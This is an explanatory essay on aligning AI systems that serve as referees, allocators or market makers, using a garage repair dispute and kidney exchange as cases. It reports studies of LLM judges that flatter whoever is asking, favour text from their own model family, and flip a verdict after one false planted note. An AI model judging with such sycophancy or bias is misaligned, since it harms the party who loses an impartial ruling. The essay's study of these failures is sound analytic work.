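# Aligning AI That Acts as Referee, Allocator or Market Maker

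## What changes when an AI serves many parties at once

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend and stay within limits that people accept. Most work in the field considers an AI that serves one party, either a user who types requests or a company that has set the system a task. This approach suits a writing assistant or a coding tool, but it works less well when people with opposed interests depend on the same decision, as when a buyer and a seller claim the same money, or forty families want the last ten places at a school.

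Whoever makes such a decision holds an institutional role, a position whose holder makes binding decisions for several parties under rules that apply to all of them. The role comes in three forms. A referee settles what happened or who is right. Judges and arbitrators are referees, and so is an online marketplace's complaints desk when it decides whether to refund a buyer who received an empty parcel. An allocator assigns scarce goods among claimants, like the office that assigns a town's school places. A market maker is a trader or formula that always offers to buy and sell, and so sets the terms on which others trade. An airport currency booth is a market maker because it posts one price for buying euros and another for selling them. An AI can fill any of these positions. Its operator is the person or body that runs it and could change its instructions, model or outputs.

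*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) gives practical reasons to use an AI as an arbiter. An AI could settle business disputes faster and at lower cost, and it could help when the two sides cannot find a human both accept as impartial. The paper also notes that a human judge's legitimacy rests on a framework of accountability, and that it is unclear what would take the place of that framework when an AI arbiter's judgment is flawed.

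The word "institution" can mislead here. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) uses the economist Douglass North's definition, a "humanly devised constraint that structures human interaction", which covers laws, contracts and customs. An institutional role is a position within such a set of rules. An AI referee applies rules to others, whereas a separate line of research proposes institutions whose rules bind the AI agents themselves. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes restraining groups of agents through monitoring, explicit norms and sanctions, and *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) sets out seven principles for populations of agents that work together.

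### The assistant and the referee

An assistant should favour its user. A tenant who asks a chatbot to draft a letter to the landlord wants the strongest honest letter, not one that gives equal space to the landlord's view. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) models the assistant's duty on that of a fiduciary, someone such as a financial adviser who must put a client's interests first. A fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest where possible, otherwise neutralise it so that it does not shape the advice, and stop the conflicted activity if neither works. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues that there must be limits on what users can get an AI to do to other people, but within those limits the assistant is on its user's side.

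A referee's job is to settle a dispute between parties, so it has to accept that their interests conflict. It should, however, remove any stake that it or its operator has in who wins.

Chatbots built to assist one user tend to favor whoever is telling the story when they judge a dispute. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tested chatbots on 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each conflict came in two versions, one told by the person the forum had cleared and one told from the other side's viewpoint. The chatbot read each version in a separate conversation and had to label the narrator "at fault" or "not at fault". In the companies' consumer apps, Gemini 3 Flash cleared both narrators in about 21% of the conflicts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 38%, DeepSeek in 43% and ChatGPT-5.3 in about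 45%.

Neither of the two labels fits a dispute in which nobody did wrong, so some of the verdicts clearing both sides may be defensible. A referee would also normally read both accounts together, and the tests date from spring 2026, several model releases ago. Even so, the tendency they measured, agreeing with whoever is asking, would disqualify a referee because the outcome would depend on which party asked.

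### Direct and social alignment

A small dispute can illustrate a referee's duty. A driver books a brake repair through a website that connects customers with garages. The garage estimates £400 and bills £900. It says it found a seized caliper, the clamp that presses the brake pads, and rang the driver, who agreed to the extra work. The driver denies getting a call. Under the website's terms, a garage may exceed its estimate only for necessary work that the customer approved. The website uses a large language model (LLM) to decide such disputes. An LLM is an AI, trained on text, that reads instructions and evidence and writes answers. Both sides upload their messages, photos and phone records. The website is the operator and earns its commission from garages.

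In *Aligned with Whom?* (Centre for Economic Policy Research discussion paper, 2022), Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. An AI is directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of any externalities, which are effects on others who neither agreed to them nor were compensated. It is socially aligned when its goals fit those of society at large and give weight to the welfare of everyone it affects.

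Direct alignment fails the driver. If the website's main aim is to keep its garages, an LLM that quietly favours them is doing what its operator wants. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that an AI perfectly aligned with the organisation that runs it can still lead to bad outcomes when that organisation's goals clash with other people's.

Social alignment looks more promising because it counts both parties' welfare, but that is different from giving each party what the rules entitle them to. Korinek and Balwit describe several social welfare functions, which are formulas that score each outcome by how well off it leaves people. In the dispute over the repair bill, the verdict moves £500 from one party to the other. A function that adds up everyone's consumption gives both verdicts the same score, because the total does not change. A Rawlsian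 function, which counts only the welfare of the worst-off person, gives a higher score to the verdict that benefits the poorer party. Neither score depends on whether the garage made the phone call. The call would matter if the calculation included the effect of verdicts on people's future honesty, but only as a means, and a judge who reasons this way may still rule against the honest party when doing so gives the higher score.

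Korinek and Balwit do not expect AI systems to follow a complete formula of this kind. They cite Kenneth Arrow's 1950 proof that no general method, short of letting one person dictate, always turns individual rankings into a complete and rational social ranking. They settle for a partial ordering, in which society may agree that A is better than both B and C but be unable to rank B against C. An AI is socially aligned as long as it never contradicts what society does agree on, so social alignment does not determine what it should do where society disagrees. For example, when two corporations compete, one firm's AI may impose large losses on the other and still count as socially aligned, because social norms permit competition. That is sensible for an AI that works for one of the rivals, but it does not settle what an AI placed between them owes to each.

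A defender of social alignment can fairly reply that society does agree that judges should be impartial, and Korinek and Balwit themselves treat rights as a common way of expressing such partial agreement. But that agreement is about the rule and how to apply it. Whether the driver owes £500 depends on the website's terms and the phone records, not on anyone's welfare. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) mentions "fair process" views of alignment, on which people who do not share values may still agree on procedures. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that an AI should meet the normative standards appropriate to its social role, as negotiated and accepted by all the relevant stakeholders. The main role they work out is the assistant's. A referee, an allocator or a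 market maker needs different standards, which have to allow for parties who adapt to them.

### Mechanisms and the four requirements

A mechanism is a rule that turns what the parties report or do into an outcome. Parties behave strategically when they choose those reports or acts for their effect on the outcome, whether or not the reports are true. Suppose the website told its LLM to split the difference between the two sides' figures for the extra work. If the garage asks for £500 and the driver offers £100, the award is £300. If the garage had asked for £700, the award would have been £400. The garage gains 50 pence for every extra pound it claims, and the driver gains in the same way by offering less. If the LLM must instead pick whichever figure is closer to its own estimate, a party that names an extreme figure risks having the other side's figure chosen, so both sides have a reason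 to stay close to what the evidence supports.

Users seldom mislead an AI assistant about what they want, because they have little to gain by it. When an AI serves several parties, such misreporting becomes a central problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise it as one of their objections to an AI that simply maximises the combined preferences of many people. They call this scheme "incentive incompatible", meaning that people can do better by misstating what they want.

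Alignment in an institutional role has four requirements. The first is neutrality, which means deciding without regard to who the parties are, except where the rules make it relevant. For example, a school allocator may have to give priority to siblings, and a repair website's terms may require better records from a garage than from a driver. Formal tests of neutrality typically swap the parties and check whether the outcome changes when it should not.

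Predictability is the degree to which parties can tell in advance how the decision-maker will decide a case. It lets people plan their conduct, and it lets many of them settle without asking for a ruling. More predictability is not always better, since rules sometimes have to change. *Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025), a talk on what AI can learn from human societies, claims that the groups that did well had institutions that let members be confident about tomorrow's rules while still allowing the group to revise them.

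Commitment is an arrangement that makes the operator keep to the announced rule even when it would benefit from breaking it. A promise on the website's help page is not a commitment, because the operator can break it in individual cases while drivers and garages see only the verdicts. A mechanism is credible if its operator cannot gain by deviating from the rule in ways the parties would not notice.

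The fourth requirement is resistance to manipulation, which means changing an outcome in one's favour through false reports, strategic trades or planted evidence. The ideal protection against false reports of preferences is precisely defined. It is a strategy-proof mechanism, in which no party can ever gain by misreporting its preferences. Such a mechanism does not protect against forged evidence, such as a fake receipt.

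### How the repair bill can go wrong

Suppose first that the LLM is biased toward polished writing. The garage has argued fifty such disputes and sends a fluent, well-ordered statement, while the driver types three angry lines on a phone. If the better-written statement wins, customers will keep losing to garages, although nothing in the terms gives garages priority. Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured this effect in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They took 15 appeal cases on which the human judges had split, had four LLMs write arguments for both sides, and gave 20 LLM set-ups acting as judges the facts and one argument from each side. They assigned the advocates to sides at random, so a judge indifferent to the quality of advocacy would have sided with each advocate about half the time. The stronger advocate typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending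 on the judge, and the strongest beat the weakest from 63% to over 90% of the time.

Some of this is proper, because a judge has to be open to argument, as Suttle and Lillis stress. They deliberately chose cases without an agreed right answer, where argument should count most. A dispute over whether billed work was "necessary" leaves much more room for eloquence than one over whether a billed phone call took place.

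The LLM may also be inconsistent. The driver might lose while a neighbour with the same bill and the same evidence wins, only because the website listed the neighbour's statement first. Suttle and Lillis point out that an LLM judge may seem unmoved by skilled advocacy only because it cannot weigh competing arguments, and so decides at random or by something irrelevant, such as the order of the parties. Their further trials suggest that at least some models fail to tell stronger arguments from weaker ones. Better models reduce the problem but don't remove it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight LLM judges on a general test of evaluation, and reversing the order of the two options changed 32% of the verdicts of a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 14.7% of those of the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7. The same experiments found that taking a majority vote among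 several LLM judges is an unreliable remedy, because the judges' errors tend to coincide. Inconsistency affects the driver even before a ruling, because nobody can advise whether £250 would be a good settlement.

Interference by the operator is harder for the parties to see. The website, worried that garages will leave, adds a line to the LLM's instructions saying that its staff have already found this driver's complaint baseless. A demonstration in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) suggests that one false line can be enough to change the verdict. Two AI judges inspected the result of the same database transfer for themselves, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also received a false pre-screening note. It deferred to the supposed expert behind the note, scored the work 0.70 where the other judge gave 0.99, and failed it. This single example from software testing shows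 that such a flip can happen, but it is little evidence of how often.

The operator doesn't need bad intentions either. Klem and Peters also presented their conflicts to the models through developer APIs. The share of double acquittals for ChatGPT-5.3 was 20% through the API and about 45% in the consumer app. For DeepSeek, it was 82% through the API and 43% in the app. They could not determine which product feature caused the difference, and a driver or a garage would be far less able to.

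Finally, a party may deceive the AI. The garage might upload a photo of a seized caliper from another car, or one made by an image generator. Something similar happened on the rental platform Airbnb. According to The Guardian's *Airbnb guest says images were altered in false £12,000 damage claim* (2025), a host falsely accused a London-based academic of causing thousands of pounds' worth of damage to an apartment, using images that she says were digitally manipulated. She pointed out inconsistencies in the images and offered an eyewitness. VICE's *Airbnb host accused of using AI to fake 16k in damage* reports that this had no effect until The Guardian began asking questions. Airbnb then refunded the whole cost of her stay, almost £4,300, and apologised. The company said that a "specialist team" reviews the evidence in such claims, so the case doesn't show how well an AI would have done. But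 an AI would have faced the same difficulty. Even an unbiased, consistent LLM that its operator couldn't influence could accept a good forgery as proof that the brakes needed the extra work.

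## Neutrality between the parties

The website's LLM may rule for the garage because the evidence supports the garage. It may also do so because the garage's statement came first or was three pages long, or because the website earns its commission from garages. The verdict reads the same in each case. Only the first reason is neutral, and no single check rules out all the others, so it helps to use three checks.

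The swap test exchanges the parties' names or the order in which their statements appear. Each file should get the same result after the swap. If the LLM rejects the £500 claim when the driver is named Smith, it should also reject it when the driver is named Jones, whether it reads the driver's file first or second. Likewise, if two school applicants exchange names and nothing else, an allocator should give the place to the same file as before.

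The irrelevance test changes only a fact that is irrelevant under the rules, and the decision should stay the same. People can fail this test too. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports that human judges in one experiment sided with a sympathetic defendant more often than students did. The test is only as good as the rules behind it, and for goods such as kidneys, choosing which facts to ignore is itself a value judgement. The swap test is a special case, because no sensible rules make surnames or reading order matter. It deserves separate treatment because anyone can run it without knowing the rules or the right answer.

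A decider fails the stake test if it gains from one result rather than another. "Decider" has to include everyone who can shape the verdict, so it covers the operator as well as the AI. Running the test means reading contracts and fee schedules, so nobody can do it by feeding cases to a model. A market maker cannot pass the test as worded, because it is a party to every trade. The most its customers can ask is that it quote them all the same prices.

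A referee can pass one test and fail another. A volunteer who has no tie to either side but always believes the last speaker passes the stake test and fails the swap test. A referee who always finds for the longer statement fails the irrelevance test but passes the swap test, because the longer statement wins in either position and under either name. An arbitrator whose sister owns the garage may decide every case correctly and still fail the stake test.

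### Splitting the difference

A rule can treat both parties equally without being neutral. The midpoint rule from the repair dispute, for example, splits the difference between demand and offer. Suppose a customer owes a supplier 60 and offers 0. If the supplier asks for 100, the award is 50, and if it asks for 200, the award is 100. An honest supplier who asks for 60 gets 30, and would have to claim 120 to recover what the customer owes.

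The midpoint rule passes the swap test because it applies one formula to both sides, and a referee with no stake in the result could use it. But the award depends entirely on two numbers the parties choose, not on the debt. If the rules entitle the supplier to the debt, the midpoint rule fails the irrelevance test, because raising the demand from 100 to 200 changes the award when it shouldn't. The rule also affects the parties unequally in this example, because the supplier can keep raising its demand, while the customer has already offered 0 and can't go lower.

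A neutral referee awards 60 in both cases. Neutrality doesn't require each side to win something, though the award may look partisan to the customer, who offered nothing and lost outright. Compromise can still be right when the evidence leaves the sum uncertain. The referee should then look for the middle of the range the evidence supports, which may be far from the midpoint between the parties' positions.

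### Reading order

Most swap tests of LLMs come from a setting simpler than a dispute. An "LLM judge" reads a question and two answers and picks the better answer, usually so that developers can compare AI systems cheaply. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested eight judges, made up of four sizes of the Qwen3 model, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. It reversed the order of the answers in LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. The weakest judge changed 32% of its verdicts, and the MiniMax releases changed between 11.7% and 14.7%. More accurate judges changed fewer verdicts, with a correlation of −0.957 across the eight judges. Capability clearly goes with neutrality here, although the evidence is one benchmark and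 two model families, and the newest MiniMax release changed the most verdicts in its family.

The figures for legal disputes are similar. Suttle and Lillis took trials in which GPT-4o had argued against GPT-5.1 over split appeal cases, and reran them with the parties and arguments in reverse order. The winner changed in 11% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge, 14% to 17% with GPT-5.1, 16% to 18% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 58% with the small GPT-5-nano on its lowest reasoning setting. An LLM may change its answer on a second run even when the order stays the same, so they also measured how often each model repeated its usual verdict when it saw no arguments. For almost every model, reversing the order changed the verdict more often than rerunning without arguments did.

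These trials also show why averages can mislead. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-nano each ruled for the first-listed party 51.3% of the time. An auditor who counted only first-party wins would pass both models, although GPT-5-nano did little better than chance.

How often a judge's verdict flips when the two answers are swapped can help to separate random error from a pull toward one position. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show this in *Who Judges Matters* with two simple models. If a judge has a preferred answer and picks it with probability *p* on each reading, independently, its verdict flips with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which never exceeds one half. If the judge ignores the content and picks whatever comes first with probability *q*, the flip probability is *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which never falls below one half. A rate well above 50% therefore points to a judge that favors one position,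 while a rate below 50% leaves the cause open. Gemma 2, an older open-weight model, flipped on 78.8% of pairs, which matches a judge that picks the first answer about 88% of the time.

Order bias is still strong in some newer models, and its size varies widely. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested models that had to choose between two summaries. The share of pairs on which a model's choice changed when the order was swapped ranged from 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1). *BayesJudge* (2026) found almost no order bias in DeepSeek-V4-Flash but a very strong one in Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose whichever text came second in both orders 794 times and whichever came first only once.

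Some of the spread comes from measurement. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied the common shortcut of reading the verdict from the first word fragment the model would produce instead of letting it write an answer. Where the model would not have opened with a verdict, the shortcut gave a flip rate of 89.7%, compared with 47.5% when the model wrote out its answer. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, showed five LLMs pairs of identical answers and called their order bias negligible. But those judges could declare a tie, and a judge that recognises identical answers may still be swayed by order when two answers are merely close.

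An AI referee does not have to be perfectly neutral to match human judges, who can be swayed by speaking order. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged debates in which one side was defending the truth. They picked the right side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. An AI referee is easier to test because it can be shown the same dispute twice in separate conversations, while a person would remember the first hearing.

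### Length, layout and familiar prose

Unlike reading order, the length of a statement is sometimes relevant, because a longer account may contain more evidence. A fair test for length bias therefore adds words that carry no information. When *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* padded answers with a fixed, harmless string, the measured bias was 54.7% for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 13% for the MiniMax releases.

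Soumik had five models judge short answers against longer versions that added filler but no new facts. The score was the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward the shorter answers at −0.12. In a control where the longer answer was more complete, all five preferred it at least 88% of the time, so they could recognise when extra length was useful.

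Layout mattered more. When shown the same content as plain prose and with headings and bullet points, four of Soumik's five judges scored between +0.40 and +0.76 in favour of the formatted version. Two human annotators, on a small sample of 30 pairs, preferred it only 57% of the time on average, against 73% to 97% for those four LLMs. These are question-and-answer tests on models from 2024 and 2025, but a similar bias would probably favour a garage's bulleted statement over the driver's three lines from a phone.

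The direction of a bias also depends on the model. In the appeal cases of Suttle and Lillis, the side making more separate arguments won 59% of the time when one version of Qwen3-8B judged, but only 43% when one version of Gemini 3 Pro did. A garage that has had fifty disputes can learn which kind of judge it faces, which gives it an advantage over a driver with only one.

The LLMs in that experiment consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, but neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their rankings are a rough standard at best.

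A referee might favor text that is familiar to it. Many parties now have an LLM write their statements, and the referee may be the same LLM or a closely related one. Awuni and colleagues tested for this preference with 9,312 judgments by four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Every family judged answers from every pair of families, in both orders, and no judge saw text it had written itself.

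Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favor their own model family by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges, a lift of 7.6 points. Yi's lift was the same. All four families showed a positive lift, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, and controlling for human ratings of quality did not shrink the effect. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others is misleading, because a family's answers may simply be better. That comparison made Qwen look heavily biased (16 percentage points) and Yi not biased at all (−0.4).

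Text from a judge's own family was also about twice as predictable to that judge, per word fragment, as other text. Controlling for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. The result is consistent with judges favouring prose that resembles what they would have written, but does not prove that they do, because something else could make a text both predictable and good.

A lift of a few points would matter only in close cases, but *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found much larger effects when an LLM compared its own text with a person's. The researchers had LLMs write new summaries for 2,245 résumés written before generative AI became common. After adjustment for quality, the larger models favoured their own summaries over the originals by 67% to 82%, on a scale where zero means no preference. They did so even when human raters thought the original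 was better. When the LLM only polished the applicant's own summary, the preference was generally weaker but mostly persisted. In simulated hiring rounds, with ten candidates competing for four interviews, those who had used the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation.

Not all LLMs prefer their own output. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and *Play Favorites* (2025) found self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but the reverse in Llama 3 8B. An operator therefore has to test the model it uses. If the résumé results carry over to disputes, the party who writes without AI is most at risk.

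### An AI that owns nothing

Some of the ways human referees go wrong require a private interest, such as a relative in the motor trade or a bribe from a garage. An LLM owns nothing, has no relatives and has no use for a bribe, which lends some support to the argument that it must be neutral.

But a model can be biased without having a stake in the outcome. Claude Haiku 4.5 gains nothing by picking the second text, and Gemma gains nothing by favouring Gemma's prose. Training can produce such leanings without anyone intending them, so a model's lack of a stake is very weak evidence that it will pass the swap test or the irrelevance test. A party can also buy an advantage without bribing anyone. A garage that knows which model the website uses can subscribe to the same model and have it write every statement, which may sway the decision.

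The argument also leaves out the website's interest in keeping its garages. The website chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides what happens to ties. Awuni and colleagues measured how much the choice of judges can matter. Compared with a balanced panel of all four families, a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates changed 18.5% of outcomes, and using the Qwen judge alone changed 22.1%. They did not measure what any operator has done with that choice, but they warn that someone could use such measurements to build a panel that favours one side. A website could do the equivalent casually, by trying several models on past disputes and keeping the one that upsets the fewest garages.

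A bias toward one side would be hard to detect from the verdicts. If the two sides are evenly matched but garages win 55% of disputes instead of 50%, the bias changes 500 verdicts in every 10,000. No single driver could notice, and an auditor would need about 400 comparable cases before a five-point gap exceeded the usual margin of error. Real disputes are not evenly matched, which makes the bias even harder to detect. The stake test is therefore worth applying even to a referee whose decisions look fine.

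### Remedies and what they cost

The standard remedy for order bias is to judge each case in both orders. Soumik kept the verdict when the two judgments agreed and recorded a tie when they did not. On MT-Bench, a set of ordinary questions with human preferences, this raised agreement with humans by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points, depending on the model. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better, it lowered agreement by 1.5 to 11.1 points, because many correct verdicts became ties.

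After a tie, a referee must still decide who pays. If the website splits the money whenever the two readings conflict, it is in effect applying the midpoint rule, and a party with a weak case has reason to make the dispute so confusing that the LLM's readings conflict. Better prompting reduces the number of ties. When Soumik also required step-by-step reasoning and scores on set criteria, Claude Sonnet 4's ties on MT-Bench fell from 32.8% to 12.5%, and its agreement with humans rose from 58.0% with the plain prompt and a single reading to 69.5%.

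It seems more sensible to treat a flip as a warning. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), the verdicts of four LLM judges matched the reference answer on 60% to 69% of the pairs where the verdict held, but on only 47% to 51% of the pairs where it flipped. A verdict that depends on reading order is therefore about as accurate as a coin toss, and the website could send such disputes to a person or ask both sides for more evidence. It should also publish how many disputes end with the same winner in both orders, because it could improve the flip rate just by letting the LLM answer "equal" more often.

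Judging in both orders does nothing to correct a judge's preference for familiar prose. Awuni and colleagues still found family effects after averaging the two orders. The lift was larger, at 21.1 points, among the pairs on which both readings agreed, although the researchers caution that these pairs are a selected group. These judges fail the irrelevance test even though they pass the swap test, at least on those pairs.

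Masking the parties' identities removes their names but not their writing style, which is enough for an LLM to respond to its own writing. The closest Xu and colleagues came to masking was instructing the screening model not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. They also tried a mixed panel, in which the screening model voted alongside two small Llama models that showed little self-preference.

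| Screening model | Bias before | With the instruction | With the mixed panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The panel did better for all three models, but no bias score was close to zero. The panel may also be a poor template for refereeing. Llama models with one and three billion parameters may show little preference partly because they are poor at telling texts apart, and two of them can outvote the stronger model. For layout, Soumik advises putting both texts into the same format before judging, which would help the driver without instructing the LLM to ignore anything.

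Developers can also train the bias out, or correct for it afterwards. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on examples that varied in order, length, format and the model that wrote the text. The judge's separate scores for two answers agreed with its direct comparison of them 65.5% of the time, up from 60.6% before this training, so about a third of its judgments still conflicted.

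*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts an LLM judge's stated confidence without changing the model. It defines bias as the gap between the judge's confidence and the rate at which humans prefer an answer, within a group such as "the first answer is longer" or "the first answer comes from the judge's own family". The correction shrinks that gap in every group it can identify, and it works best for biases that the user names in advance. It holds only on average over a group, so a referee's individual verdict may still depend on which answer it reads first. It also has to learn from past human decisions, so if the website's staff used to favour garages, the corrected LLM will too.

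None of these techniques affects the operator's stake in the outcome. The website could charge both sides the same fee whoever wins, and have the model chosen by a body that both drivers and garages accept. But it would still have some reason to please garages, because a garage may bring it fifty disputes while a driver will probably bring one.

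## Whose values an allocator applies: the case of kidney exchange

Even an allocator that has no stake in the outcome and treats every name alike has to decide which patient gets a kidney. Kidney exchange is a good case to study because software already makes part of that decision, and researchers have tried to give the software the public's values.

Many people with kidney failure have a relative or friend who is willing to donate a kidney but is medically incompatible with them. A kidney exchange lets these patients trade donors. If Ada's donor suits Ben and Ben's donor suits Ada, both can have a transplant. Patients who can't trade usually wait for a kidney from someone who has died. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (Chang, Khare and Shmoys, 2026) puts the US waiting list at over 90,000 people in 2025, most of whom wait three to five years.

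### How an exchange finds matches

The operator starts from a compatibility graph, which has a point for each patient-donor pair and an arrow from one pair to another wherever the first pair's donor could give to the second pair's patient. A cycle is a loop of arrows in which each donor gives to the next patient and the last donor gives to the first patient. A chain starts with an altruistic donor, who offers a kidney without being paired with a patient.

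Hospitals perform all the transplants in a cycle at the same time because a donor might back out once their own patient has a kidney. Every extra pair needs another operating room and surgical team, so exchanges typically cap cycles at two, three or four pairs. Chains can run longer because each patient receives a kidney before their own donor gives one. If a donor backs out, the next pair loses the transplant it hoped for but still has a donor to trade.

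A donor can give only one kidney, so two cycles that share a pair cannot both go ahead. Choosing the best set of cycles and chains that don't overlap is the clearing problem. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, write it in the standard form:

maximise ∑ *w*(*c*) · *x*(*c*), summed over every *c* in *C*

subject to ∑ *x*(*c*) ≤ 1 for every pair *v*, summed over every *c* that contains *v*

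*C* is the list of all the cycles and chains that the length limits allow, and *c* is one of them. *x*(*c*) is 1 if the exchange carries out *c* and 0 if it does not. Each arrow in the graph has a weight for how much that transplant counts, and *w*(*c*) is the sum of the weights in *c*. The constraint stops any pair from taking part twice. If every arrow has weight 1, the best solution is the one with the most transplants. With a cap above two pairs, no known method solves every large case quickly, so exchanges use specialised optimisation software, known as a solver.

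### A tie between two patients

Freedman and colleagues use three patient-donor pairs to illustrate the problem. Suppose Ada has blood type A and her donor has type B. Ben and Bea both have type B, and both their donors have type A. Ada's donor can give to Ben or to Bea, and either of their donors can give to Ada. There are two possible cycles, Ada with Ben and Ada with Bea, each with a weight of 2. Both include Ada, so the constraint allows only one. The total weight is 2 either way, and either Ben or Bea gets no kidney.

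The swap test cannot break this tie. Suppose the exchange favours the younger patient. If Ben and Bea traded names and nothing else, the kidney would still go to whoever was younger, so the rule passes. Rules that favour the older patient or the longest wait also ignore names, so they pass too, even though the three rules can choose different patients. The irrelevance test could distinguish between them, but only after somebody has decided whether age and waiting time are relevant.

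Tossing a coin doesn't avoid that decision, though it is a reasonable rule when nobody can agree on which facts should count. If Ben has waited nine years and Bea one, using a coin toss means deciding that the eight extra years are irrelevant.

Leaving the choice to the solver is harder to defend, because an arbitrary choice doesn't give every pair an equal chance. When several solutions are equally good, the solver returns one of them, and which one depends on details of the software that have nothing to do with the patients. Chang and colleagues measured the effect on 25 test pools built from a US exchange's records, each with 200 pairs and 10 altruistic donors. They compared the solver's default choices with a lottery over all the solutions that gave the most transplants. They set the lottery's odds to make the lowest chance of selection for any pair as high as possible, then the next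 lowest, and so on. The lottery gave about a one-in-five chance to pairs that the default solver was practically certain to leave out. Shuffling the order of the variables and constraints before running the solver did almost as well. An operator who could shuffle them and doesn't is responsible for the result, even though nobody chose to exclude those pairs. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (2023) found very few papers on how to choose fairly among equally good solutions.

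Maximising the number of transplants is also a choice of values. In a second example from Freedman and colleagues, a pair with a type AB patient and a type O donor can join either a three-pair cycle or a two-pair cycle. The standard algorithm must take the three-pair cycle, so the other patient in the two-pair cycle never gets a kidney, even if a lottery chooses among the largest solutions. Giving that patient any chance means sometimes accepting two transplants instead of three. Chang and colleagues prove that, when exchanges use cycles of two and three pairs, including any one pair that could be in a cycle reduces the total by at most three transplants. Most people would probably still put the number of transplants first, but that is a moral judgement and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

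Real exchanges don't always put the number of transplants first. In *Revising Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program Priority Points*, Woodbury and Stewart describe how a committee weighted matches in the US national pilot exchange in 2015. Every match earned 100 points. A very close tissue match added 200, a patient who had once donated an organ added 150, and a patient whose immune system would reject at least 80% of donors added 125. The solver maximised total points, so a two-way exchange with one very close tissue match (400 points) would beat a three-way exchange with no extra points (300).

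The committee proposed cutting the bonus for close tissue matches and giving more points to the patients who are hardest to match. Freedman and colleagues call such committee weights opaque and ad hoc. That seems a little harsh here, since the committee published its point values, tested 24 alternatives on 136 past match runs and invited public comment. But patients would have had trouble seeing the effect of the revision. When the new points took effect, UNOS told the exchange's users in *KPD system priority points updated* that the changes were "not visible to users". *An Early Look at the OPTN Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program’s New...* (Booker, Leishman and colleagues, 2021) found no statistically significant effect.

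### Learning weights from a survey

Freedman and colleagues wanted to replace the committee's judgement with weights estimated from ordinary people's views. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

In the first survey, 100 people each named four patient attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Two researchers sorted the answers into categories and dropped those that the US system already used. Age came first, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, although the instructions had given age as an example. Health problems linked to behaviour, such as drinking, had 53 in favour and 5 against, and other health problems had 44 and 9. Support then fell to 18 mentions for having dependants and 9 for criminal record, so the researchers kept only the top three categories.

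They gave each attribute two possible values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. This gives eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people saw all 28 pairs and chose which patient in each pair should get the only kidney.

The researchers converted these 8,092 answers into weights with the Bradley–Terry model, which is also used to rate players from match results. The model gives each profile *i* a score *p*(*i*), and the probability that people choose *i* over *j* is *p*(*i*) / (*p*(*i*) + *p*(*j*)). The top profile has a score of 1 and the runner-up 0.236, so the model predicts that about 81% of people would choose the first over the second. The table shows these weights beside a second set that keeps the same order but spaces the profiles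 evenly.

| Patient | Weight from the survey | Evenly spaced weight |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, no cancer | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer in remission | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30, heavy drinker, no cancer | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70, light drinker, no cancer | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer in remission | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer in remission | 0.024 | 0.995 |
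| 70, heavy drinker, no cancer | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer in remission | 0.003 | 0.993 |

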